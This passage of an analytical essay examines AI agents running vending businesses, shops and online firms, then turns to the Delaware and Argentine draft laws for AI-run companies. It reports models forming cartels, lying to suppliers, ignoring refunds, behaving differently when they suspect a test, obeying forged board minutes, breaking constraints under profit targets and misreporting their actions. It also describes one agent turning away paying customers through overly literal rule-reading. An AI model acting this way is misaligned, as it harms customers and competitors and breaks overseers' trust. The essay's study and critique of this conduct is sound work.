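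Some of this bad behaviour is familiar, since human buyers also bluff about rival quotes. Price-fixing is more serious because it is a crime in the United States. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high.

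Fable 5 knew it was breaking a rule. It wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, and later proposed price floors and ways to divide up products with its rivals.

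Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with other agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 once abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3's prices. Where a truce was an agreement to keep prices up, customers were better off once it collapsed, and the agreement, not the breach, would have been the problem under competition law. Commentators nonetheless treated the broken truces as misconduct.

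Opus 5's reasoning is clearest in how it handled refunds. Across six arena games it refunded customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. In one run Opus 5 worked out that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. Agents could complain to management, but TechRepublic notes that every complaint got the same automated reply and led to no action. In the earlier formula for law-breaking, Opus 5 was in the position of a manager whose chance of getting caught, *p*, is zero.

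### How much comes from the instruction?

The models were told to make a profit, which explains why their misconduct nearly always helped their bank balance. They all had the same goal, so whether a model lied or cheated to reach it depended on its training. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, so the goal cannot have required lying.

Some results suggest that agents earn less when they behave better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench: Better Alignment, Worse Performance* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and also earned less than Opus 5. But the models differ in many other ways, including how well they bargain. The results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also show that an agent can treat people decently and win.

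If honest agents always earned less, competition would push companies towards dishonest ones. This evidence suggests that an owner can have an agent that is both honest and profitable, at least in a vending business. However, a test that never punishes lying will tend to overstate how much dishonest agents would earn.

The models may also have behaved badly because they knew the business was not real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Its successor, Fable 5.2, was more suspicious. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model remembered details of the research paper describing the test. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices, bargained weakly and ranked twelfth.

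A model might lie in a simulation because nobody in it is real, or behave well because it suspects a test, so its conduct in a real shop could be better or worse. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, but five days later Andon Labs published its account of Opus 5's lies and cartels. TechFeed paraphrases Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, as replying that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a test from a real business. Until someone does, the simulations are good evidence of what these models can do under a profit target, and weaker evidence of how often they would do it with real customers.

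### Real shops and real money

The first real trials produced an almost opposite problem. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and was told to "generate profits" by stocking popular products. It gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks worth about $15. The shop lost money. Claude had a profit-maximiser's goal, but its training had made it eager to please whoever was talking to it.

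Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend: Phase Two* (2025), used newer models, and the business did better, but two incidents showed that the agents still weren't checking the law. One agent was ready to lock in a price for onions months ahead until somebody mentioned that a 1958 statute bans onion futures. It also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. There was no sign that it meant to break the law in either case. A human shopkeeper might not know about the onion ban either, but would probably know about the minimum wage.

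The Wall Street Journal put a similar machine in its newsroom, with a separate AI acting as chief executive to supervise the agent that ran the shop. According to the paper's account (Stern, 2025), a reporter uploaded a forged document stating that the business was a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose. The document included fun for the newspaper's staff in that purpose. Forged board minutes suspended the AI chief executive's powers and all profit-making. After some resistance, the agents accepted the documents. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters got the entire stock for free and the machine went bankrupt.

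The models were easier to fool in 2025 than they are now, but the prank exposed a weakness in the view that an AI manager's objective is whatever its owner writes. The agents pursued whatever someone could convince them the owner had written, whereas a human chief executive who received such minutes would call a director to check them.

By August 2025 Andon Labs had placed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says agents made all the business decisions, while people could help with ordering and restocking for a fee. Andon Labs then moved on to whole shops.

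Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Its owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The company said it otherwise let Luna "do whatever it wanted", according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found Luna in charge of hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greeted customers and filled the shelves.

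The shop has not been a commercial success. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (The Star, 2026) describes a visit by a New York Times reporter, who found empty windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and far too many candles. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, Slashdot relayed a report that the shop had hardly any customers and was losing money fast.

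Luna's treatment of people is harder to judge. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop, watched its employees and mistakenly tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan. An AI system wrote that summary from news reports, so it is weak evidence of Luna's motives. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs built in protections for the staff, so they do not depend on Luna's good nature. If they fare well, that will mainly show that Luna's owners limited what it could do.

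Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent named Mona, which had a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes strong business after two weeks, but that is too soon to tell whether customers came because Mona managed the café well or because they were curious about it.

The newest trial is the most useful because it used real money and wrote some limits into the task. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real online businesses at the end of November 2026, with $1,000 per business. They had 77 hours to make a profit. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours and easy refunds.

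*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little and sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203, and Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256. Faisal describes Astra as reading the rules very literally. It turned away paying customers because of a delivery deadline and would not accept a website's terms of service on a business's behalf.

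When sign-up forms asked for a date of birth, Gemini twice entered an invented one, while Fable refused because it considered this a false statement about identity. An earlier Fable model had lied to simulated suppliers when given a profit target. The newer model may be more honest, it may take real forms more seriously than imaginary suppliers, or it may treat official-looking questions differently from haggling. Five businesses per model and three days of trading are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

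### When a target meets a limit

Running a shop mixes many decisions together. Other tests isolate the moment when an agent can reach its target only by crossing a line.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 workplace tasks of this kind, each in two versions. In one, the instructions demanded a particular result. In the other, the only pressure came from a performance target. The rate at which models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine of the 12 between 30% and 50%. When later asked to judge what they had done, the same models often recognised it as wrong. As with Fable 5, being able to recognise an act as wrong evidently didn't stop them from doing it.

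Those models are a year old, and training has since greatly reduced at least one kind of overreach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could get further by going outside its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures whether a model stays within the boundary it was given, so an agent that does well on it would also stay within a boundary that a business had drawn in the wrong place.

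Clear limits in the instructions can also help. TechRepublic mentions a test of AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which an explicit instruction not to use coercion reduced the worst escalation in every model. An owner who objects to a particular method should therefore prohibit it explicitly, although, as with any contract, the owner has to think of the method first.

An owner may also prefer not to think about it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) studied the people who give the orders. In the main task, participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Other participants had a machine report for them. Of those who had to write an explicit rule for each outcome, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2", roughly three-quarters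 stayed honest. Of those who only set a dial between accuracy and profit, no more than 16% asked for full honesty.

The dial gave people an excuse because they could ask for profit without telling the machine to lie, much as a company's owner can set a profit target without asking how it is met.

Köbis and colleagues also compared language models with human agents who received written orders. Both usually followed honest instructions. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, people often refused, even though obeying would have paid them more, while the models mostly complied. In one comparison, 42% of people complied, while the model complied in 93% of its responses. Warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance, and worked best when they named the specific act and appeared right next to the order. A general reminder to be ethical had much less effect.

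The models in that study are older than the ones in Andon Labs' recent tests, and current models may refuse more. But the finding about the dial concerns how people behave, so better models will not fix it. A more capable agent needs less explanation, so its owner can know even less about what it does.

### More agents, less checking

A company run by AI would probably use a team of agents. According to Fortune, Andon Labs' shops have a lead agent that acts as chief executive, and agents under it handle purchasing, logistics and customers. Ideally, the agents would catch each other's mistakes.

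*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. It traced much of the difference on software and consulting tasks to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams made fewer checks and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on.

A simple calculation shows how this can cancel out the advantage of numbers. Suppose an agent working alone would catch a certain danger half the time. Ten independent agents with the same habits would almost certainly catch it between them. But if each relies on the others, and its own chance of catching the danger falls to 5%, the team's chance is:

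**1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%**

The team of ten now does worse than one agent alone. If the agents are copies of one model and tend to miss the same things, the team does even worse.

Letting the agents talk in a group or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety did help, as did having the coordinating agent write down the safety requirements for everyone. Companies have long used these organisational remedies with people. Because the arrangement of the agents can go wrong even when the model and the instruction are fine, a model's good conduct in isolation is poor evidence of how a firm that runs on hundreds of copies of it will behave.

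### Can training supply a conscience?

If its developer trained it to care about the harm it does, an AI manager could have something that works like a human manager's conscience (the *c* in the earlier formula), whether or not it feels anything.

The trials show that training can make models refuse to break the law. Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Opus 5.5 kept refusing to join cartels, which would presumably have been profitable. Nobody in these simulations could punish the models, so fear of a penalty is a poor explanation for their refusals.

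But Fable 5's limits were odd. It fixed prices and lied to suppliers but balked at the insurance claim. Andon Labs cautiously suggests that its limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm the act does. Training would tend to produce such limits if developers could penalise only the misconduct they noticed. These limits would fail when nobody else would ever find out, which is when human guilt is most valuable. The suggestion rests on a handful of examples, though, and Opus 5.5's open lying about prices doesn't fit it especially well.

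Trained values can also change overnight when a model is updated. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, Opus 4.6 lied to a customer about having processed a refund and tried to coordinate prices. Futurism describes the model's satisfaction when the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.8 behaved noticeably better in May 2026, but Fable 5 partly reverted in June. Opus 5 joined a cartel in every arena game that summer, and Opus 5.5 joined none in September. A company that had upgraded each time would have had four managers with different standards of conduct in about four months, possibly without anyone on the board noticing.

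So trained values can partly substitute for a conscience. A board that relied on them would need to test each new version of the AI in the company's own business before putting it in charge, checking especially for profitable harms that nobody is likely to report.

### What developers tell their models about bad orders

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including when a business gives an improper order.

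*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, tells Claude to treat a business that deploys it like a relatively trusted employer and to follow reasonable instructions without demanding reasons. That trust does not extend to requests for anything illegal or seriously harmful. A business can restrict what Claude does for customers but cannot turn Claude against them, for example by having it break consumer protection law. Claude should also be honest with people it does not work for, such as the other side in a negotiation, although it need not represent their interests.

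Anthropic's reasoning in the constitution resembles Elhauge's argument about corporate managers. Anthropic describes human conscience and professional culture as a backstop for situations the law fails to cover, and wants Claude's work to have the same backstop. Opus 5.5 clearly breached this standard when it invented a price history. Anthropic also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which Fable 5 failed to do.

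OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 editions, relies more on a ranking of authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the business that builds on the model, then those of the user. One of the top-level rules forbids the model to take illegal actions, so a business cannot order it to fix prices. But the model should not appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality, so while it should refuse to take part in a crime, it should not go to the police on its own initiative. Anthropic similarly tells Claude, for now, not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Under either company's rules, an AI manager could not decide on its own to tell a journalist about wrongdoing, as a human employee could.

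Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, from September 2026, puts human control first. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An AI manager that could reach its profit target only by evading a limit would therefore have to miss the target. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

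The three approaches give much the same result when an order is clearly illegal or would break a rule the company has accepted, but they offer less guidance on lawful harm. The haulage company's night plan, for example, is legal and slightly more profitable but much worse for the neighbours. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should weigh how severe and widespread a harm is, so it might well object. But it should also give a business the benefit of the doubt when there is plausibly a legitimate reason for an instruction, and extra profit from a legal service is a very ordinary business reason. OpenAI's ranking leaves even more of the choice to the company.

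Microsoft's emphasis on control would protect the neighbours least. Human control protects well against an AI that would run trucks all night against the board's wishes. But if the board wants the night plan, a perfectly obedient AI will carry it out. An AI with strong scruples would protect the neighbours better but would be harder to correct when its scruples were wrong. No developer has found a way to avoid this trade-off, and Anthropic and OpenAI both settle for an AI that may decline an instruction but may not resist human control.

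### Who chose these values?

If a few developers' models came to manage a large share of companies, those developers, whom nobody elected, would decide how thousands of businesses treat their workers and neighbours. They sell their models to these businesses, which gives them a reason not to make the models too scrupulous. They would also probably care more about preventing scandals that embarrass them than slow, dull harms like noise and fumes. Human managers' consciences differ, so one manager will often reject a bad idea that another likes. When a single developer gets something wrong, every company that uses its model could make the same mistake at the same time.

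Defenders of trained values can answer that the gap in the law remains if developers decline to fill it. A model always has some dispositions, so if developers don't choose its values, it will have values that nobody chose. Outsiders can also criticize a published document in a way they can't criticize a chief executive's private conscience. They can compare *Claude's Constitution* with what Claude does in a vending test and point out that Claude lies. It is also not entirely new for one institution to shape the attitudes of many managers. Acemoglu and colleagues' wage study suggests that business schools have done so, with curricula that the public never voted on.

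The reply is convincing for a short list of rules. Hardly anyone would object if every AI manager in the country refused to fix prices, lie to suppliers or cheat customers out of refunds, and most of these acts are already illegal. The reply is much less convincing for questions such as whether a dollar of harm to the neighbours should count as 2 cents of cost or 20. Reasonable people disagree about that, a lot of money depends on the answer, and a developer has no better claim to settle it than anyone else. Letting owners choose among models with different values would help only if they wanted a model with scruples, since an owner who wants the night plan could choose an AI that won't object to it.

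## What goals do the Delaware and Argentine bills for AI-run companies set?

Legislators could set a goal for AI managers instead of leaving the choice to owners and developers. Delaware and Argentina have both drafted laws for AI-run companies. The Delaware draft leaves the goal almost entirely to the company's owner. Argentina's government has proposed a general companies law that defines every company by the benefits it produces for its members.

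### What the Delaware draft would create

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AIC has exactly one owner, whom the draft calls the member. The owner designates an AI agent as manager to run the business. The AIC can sue and be sued in its own name.

AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets companies try something new under supervision with some rules relaxed. A committee of officials, lawyers and AI specialists would admit them one at a time, for tests of up to 24 months. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

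Only an entity formed in Delaware can apply to the programme, so a founder would have to apply through another company. An AIC may also test its business only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities and not individuals. Read literally, this definition would let an AIC supply restaurants but not run a shop like Andon Market.

### The stated purpose and the AI's goal

Under § 81-102, an AI agent is software that makes autonomous decisions and acts "to implement specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The sandbox chapter defines AI as working towards objectives that humans set. The drafters evidently didn't want an AI to pick its own goal, but they didn't require anyone to choose a particular goal, write it down or file it with the state.

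The owner must file a statement of purpose in the AIC's public certificate of formation, describing the nature, purpose and scope of the business in reasonable detail. Section 81-203 allows any lawful purpose except banking, whether or not the AIC is meant to make a profit. The statement identifies the company's business but need not say what the company should aim for in running it. For example, a company formed to carry freight could try to do so as cheaply as possible, as safely as possible, or with the least disturbance to the neighbours.

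The AIC also has an operating agreement, which § 81-301 requires the AI to follow. The agreement must summarise the AI's "structure, abilities, and training", but need not state the AI's objective. This omission is odd because an AI's goal depends so much on its instructions. If neither document mentioned the goal, an owner could replace "treat each dollar of harm to others as a dollar of cost" with "maximise profit" without amending either.

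### Does the AI owe the company loyalty?

Delaware's LLC law gives the manager fiduciary duties by default, but the AIC draft does not expressly give the AI any. Under the draft's Section 81-405, a single sentence, the owner owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care.

The owner's duty would be hard to enforce. Under § 81-702, only the owner may sue in the AIC's name, so an owner who mistreated the company would have to sue itself. A later owner, or perhaps a receiver or bankruptcy trustee, might bring the claim.

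The duty might not require much anyway. In *Anadarko v. Panhandle* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the interests of its parent. If judges treated AICs the same way, a solvent AIC's interests would be the same as its owner's.

A lawyer could argue that general agency law gives the AI duties too. Section 81-301 makes the manager "an agent of the AIC", and § 81-105 lets general principles of law and equity fill gaps where they are consistent with the chapter. Agents ordinarily must be loyal to whoever they represent, take reasonable care and follow lawful instructions. The draft's definition of "person" includes an AI agent when the word refers to the manager, which makes it easier to treat the AI as capable of having duties.

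On the other side, the section on the standard of conduct mentions only the owner, and a court could take that as deliberate. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents. § 81-301 may call the AI an agent only to make clear that its contracts bind the company.

Imposing a duty on the AI would change little, though the argument for it is respectable. The AI could not pay damages, and the owner can already replace or retrain it. A duty of loyalty might help if the AI steered the company's purchases towards its own developer. It would not help the neighbours, since the AI would owe its loyalty to the company.

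### What a haulage AIC would have to pursue

Suppose the haulage company with the new depot is an AIC. Its stated purpose is "to carry freight by road for businesses in Delaware", though officials might ask for more detail. The AI can choose the day, evening or night plan. The night plan earns the most and does by far the most harm.

All three plans carry freight, so the stated purpose permits them all. If the operating agreement contains only the required summary, it gives no basis for choosing among them. The AIC chapter requires the AI to record its actions and the company to have enough capital. Both requirements can be met under any of the plans, and other laws allow all three. If agency law did impose a duty of loyalty, the AI would have to serve the company, which favours the night plan unless the owner has said otherwise.

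So this AIC would have to stay in the freight business, obey the law, keep enough money and follow its operating agreement. Nothing in the draft would oblige it to maximise profit. Its objective can be written as:

**Choose *a* to maximise *O(a)*, subject to *a* ∈ *L* and *a* ∈ *P*.**

*O(a)* measures how well decision *a* serves the goal the owner has given the AI. *L* is still the set of lawful decisions, and *P* is the set that falls within the stated purpose. In an AIC, *O(a)* replaces shareholder value, which is the goal the law sets for an ordinary Delaware corporation.

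Most commercial owners would presumably ask for profit and get the night plan. But an owner who preferred the day plan could say so openly, because an AIC has no other shareholders to object. The draft therefore gives a considerate owner more security than a corporation with many shareholders would, but it does not require owners to be considerate.

The sandbox can also make *L* larger. An applicant may ask for exemptions from state statutes, regulations and licensing requirements, though the agency that enforces a rule can refuse. If a Delaware regulation restricted night deliveries and the responsible agency agreed to waive it, a night delivery plan that had been illegal would become lawful. The company would still be subject to criminal law, consumer protection law and civil damages.

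### Putting a limit in the purpose

An owner could write a legally enforceable limit into the statement of purpose, such as "to carry freight by road between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m." Under § 81-601, a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that acted outside its purpose, and the court could order a milder remedy instead. The owner would also be liable if it allowed night deliveries that it knew, or should have known, were outside the purpose.

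The owner could remove this restraint at any time, because Section 81-202 lets the owner amend the purpose by filing new text, without anyone else's agreement. An owner who found that night work paid better could change the clause before sending out any trucks. This would be harder during the sandbox, because officials can also suspend an AIC whose activities go beyond its approved application.

Owners also have a reason to leave such limits out. Each limit adds another way they could become personally liable, so a careful lawyer would probably recommend the broadest purpose that still counts as reasonably detailed.

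### What the AI knows, and when the owner pays

Proving what a company knew or intended is difficult when software made the decision. Section 81-103 therefore presumes that the AI and the AIC know any fact the AI possesses, retains or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the AI intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen.

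An AIC in DuPont's position could hardly plead ignorance if its AI held files containing the evidence about C8. Taken literally, the words "can derive" would also cover a danger the AI had never considered, if it could have worked it out from, say, published chemistry, as a strong model might. The AIC would probably be allowed to rebut the presumption, but the draft doesn't explain how. The presumption about intent is narrower because it depends on what a prudent human would foresee. If the AI could have predicted an illness but a prudent human would not have, the AIC might be presumed to know of the danger but not to have intended the harm.

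These presumptions apply to the AI and the AIC, not to the owner. Under § 81-303, an AIC's debts are its own. If the AIC has adequate capital, nobody can hold the owner liable merely because the AIC was the owner's instrument or agent. The main exceptions are for business outside the stated purpose and for an owner who "used the AIC to engage in fraud or any willful violation of law".

A violation counts as wilful if the person who committed it knew, or should have known, that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. This is stricter than the bad-faith test for directors' oversight duty. But an owner's liability also depends on what "used" means. Suppose an owner tells an AI to maximise profit and asks no questions, and the AI dumps waste illegally. The owner is liable if setting the target counts as using the AIC to break the law, but not if "used" means that the owner wanted the crime.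 Under the second reading, asking no questions protects the owner even though it let the dumping happen.

The capital rules might also weaken the owner's protection. An AIC must have enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that much in cash or something close to it.

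Suppose the minimum is $500,000. An AIC with $4 million in assets and $3 million in debts passes the asset test. Then a court orders it to pay $5 million to people its trucks have injured. It now needs more than $8.5 million in assets and is at least $4.5 million short. Section 81-402 requires the owner to add whatever capital is necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and § 81-403 lets creditors enforce that obligation. On a literal reading, the injured people could make the owner cover the shortfall.

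But § 81-303 provides that the owner is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the owner. A court would have to reconcile these provisions. If the duty to add capital prevailed, an AI told to protect its owner's money would have to take large injuries seriously. If the owner's liability protection prevailed, the AI could ignore much of any harm too large for the company to pay for.

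### Officials and lawful harm

The sandbox gives officials some power over harm that is otherwise legal. Applicants must describe the risks to the public, including people who do no business with the AIC, and the committee may attach conditions to its approval. For example, it could let the haulage AIC operate only during the day. The Secretary of State, who administers the sandbox, could also suspend an AIC for conduct "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents", even if the conduct broke no law.

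This is the strongest protection the neighbours would have, but it does not cover everyone equally. Before approving a plan, the committee must decide whether the plan protects counterparties if the test fails. The draft sets no similar requirement for everyone else. People across the state line in Pennsylvania are not Delaware residents. Nobody can appeal the committee's decisions to a court.

The draft is better on record-keeping. The sandbox participant (the AIC's owner) must keep business records, including all the AI's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the test. Officials can inspect them on request. Other people would have more difficulty getting access, because many records submitted to the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). But the draft does not require anyone to preserve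 the model, which an expert would need to rerun a decision.

All of these powers belong to the temporary sandbox. According to Spotlight Delaware, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make the AIC law permanent if the tests go well. If legislators made only the AIC chapter permanent, owners could still freely set the AI's goal, but officials could no longer object to lawful harm.

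### Who wants the bill, and who objects

Work on the bill began in July 2025, when Governor Matt Meyer signed a joint resolution on an AI sandbox. Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) reports that the state's AI Commission was to draft legislation by January 2026. The principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger. When Spotlight Delaware asked him whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, he replied "fair enough", but did not think any company would do this in practice.

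Norm Ai, a company that sells AI for legal and compliance work, leads a public-private partnership that is developing the framework for industry to take part. Its founder, John Nay, tested whether language models could predict courts' views on fiduciary duty. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail. They want these companies to have a legal identity so that people can trace the companies' actions and sue them for damages. If the United States does not offer one, they expect the business to move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

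That is a good argument for giving AI-run companies a legal form, but not for leaving the AI's goal unspecified. Requiring owners to file the goal would burden them little. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also call democratically made law "the ultimate source of AI alignment", meaning that law can turn human values into instructions an AI can follow. The draft does little of this, and doesn't even require the legal standard that Nay's earlier research recommended adding to an AI's instructions.

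Delaware also has a financial motive. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would add to this. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. Supporters also say the problem already exists. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee behind the proposal, said Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms although nobody was clearly accountable when such agents went wrong.

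The most prominent critic is James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee. On 26 October 2026 Comer wrote to Meyer asking for documents, including details of safety assessments and of the industry's involvement. In its announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, the committee cited potential harm and a lack of transparency. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting states' AI programmes. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the owner's liability shield too generous and thought its supporters had not properly justified it.

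Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. As of 19 November, no legislator had introduced the bill, though Spotlight Delaware expected one to do so in 2027. To pass, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber, because it imposes a tax.

### Earlier laws on companies run by software

Quinn notes that several states already recognise businesses governed through software on a blockchain, a digital ledger kept on many computers. Vermont passed such a law in 2018. In 2021 Wyoming created a form of LLC for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members usually hold digital tokens and vote on proposals that a program then carries out. The original Wyoming law let founders declare a DAO "algorithmically managed" as long as somebody could update its code, and members owed no fiduciary duties unless the founding documents provided for them.

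A typical DAO program follows rules that people wrote in advance. It might pay a supplier once the holders of a majority of tokens had voted yes, but it would not decide whether trucks should run at night. The DAO's members still make most choices that require judgment, so these laws could specify little about the program's goal without causing much trouble. The Delaware draft also specifies little about the goal of an agent that would make those choices itself.

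### Argentina's bill

On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill that would replace Argentina's companies law of 1972 and allow automated companies and DAOs. The Senate took it up on 24 June (Perfil, *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos*, 2026). Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended it before a Senate committee (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). Critics raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The government was still promoting the bill at the end of July (Bianchi, *Avanza la ley de empresas sin empleados en Argentina*, 2026).

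The first article of Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), the government's preliminary draft, comes closer to stating a goal than the Delaware text does. It defines a company as one or more people who contribute to a lawful activity intended to produce direct or indirect benefits for the members. The company's statutes may direct those benefits to any use. A haulage company could therefore give all its profits to a hospital, but it could still earn them by running trucks all night. The article defines a company but does not tell a manager how to decide, so an AI would still need instructions.

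Argentina's government has promoted companies without humans, but its bill would still require some. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that human shareholders would be optional. Even the DAO, the most autonomous type, would need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature. At formation, it would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations.

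The promoter's liability is a limited safeguard because it ends once the DAO is properly registered and the company takes over those obligations. The DAO then pays for any damage its software causes out of its own assets. Its administrators, who must be human, are liable for intentional wrongdoing, abuse of their powers, and breaches of the law, the statutes or their instructions. None of these rules gives them a duty to prevent lawful harm to outsiders.

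A separate bill in Argentina's lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, goes further. It would require every automated company to appoint a person living in Argentina to answer for the system's lawful operation and for the company's obligations to workers, consumers and the tax office. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, administrators and members who had tolerated the vacancy could become personally liable for obligations that arose during it. Larger or riskier companies would need insurance, and all automated companies would have to keep records that let authorities reconstruct important decisions.

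| | Delaware AIC | Argentine government's DAO | Lower house's automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whatever the owner chooses, within the stated purpose | Benefits for the members, under the general definition of a company | None specific to the AI |
| Required human role | A contact for the owner | Administrators, and a promoter at formation | A compliance officer living in Argentina |
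| Who pays for harm | The AIC, and in some cases its owner | The company, and administrators for their own wrongdoing | The company, with insurance if it is large or risky |

The lower house's bill also requires courts and others to interpret it in a way that protects the general interest, outsiders acting in good faith, consumers and workers. A judge could use that principle to settle an unclear provision, but it does not direct a company to weigh those interests in its business decisions. The compliance officer would have good reason to stop an AI from falsifying tax returns, but much less reason to interfere with a lawful night plan.

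## Could a company's charter give an AI manager a broader purpose?

Neither the Delaware draft nor the Argentine bills would make an AI weigh the lawful harm it does to outsiders. Delaware already requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to weigh such harm. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to benefiting people other than its shareholders. Its directors must be human, but they could write this broader purpose into an AI's instructions.

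### How a public benefit corporation works

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be, for example, artistic, religious, scientific or economic, and it can consist of reducing a harm. Section 365 requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the named benefit. A trucking company that named literacy as its benefit would still have to consider the people living beside its depot.

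Most constituency statutes allow directors to consider the interests of people other than shareholders but don't require it. Britain's section 172 does require it, but only as part of serving the shareholders. Delaware's section 365 goes further than either because it treats other people's interests as ends in themselves.

Courts have little power to enforce the duty, though. Directors satisfy it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and avoid decisions that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is close to the test for waste, which shareholders almost never prove. Directors also owe no duty to the people the company affects, such as its neighbours, so those people cannot sue to enforce it.

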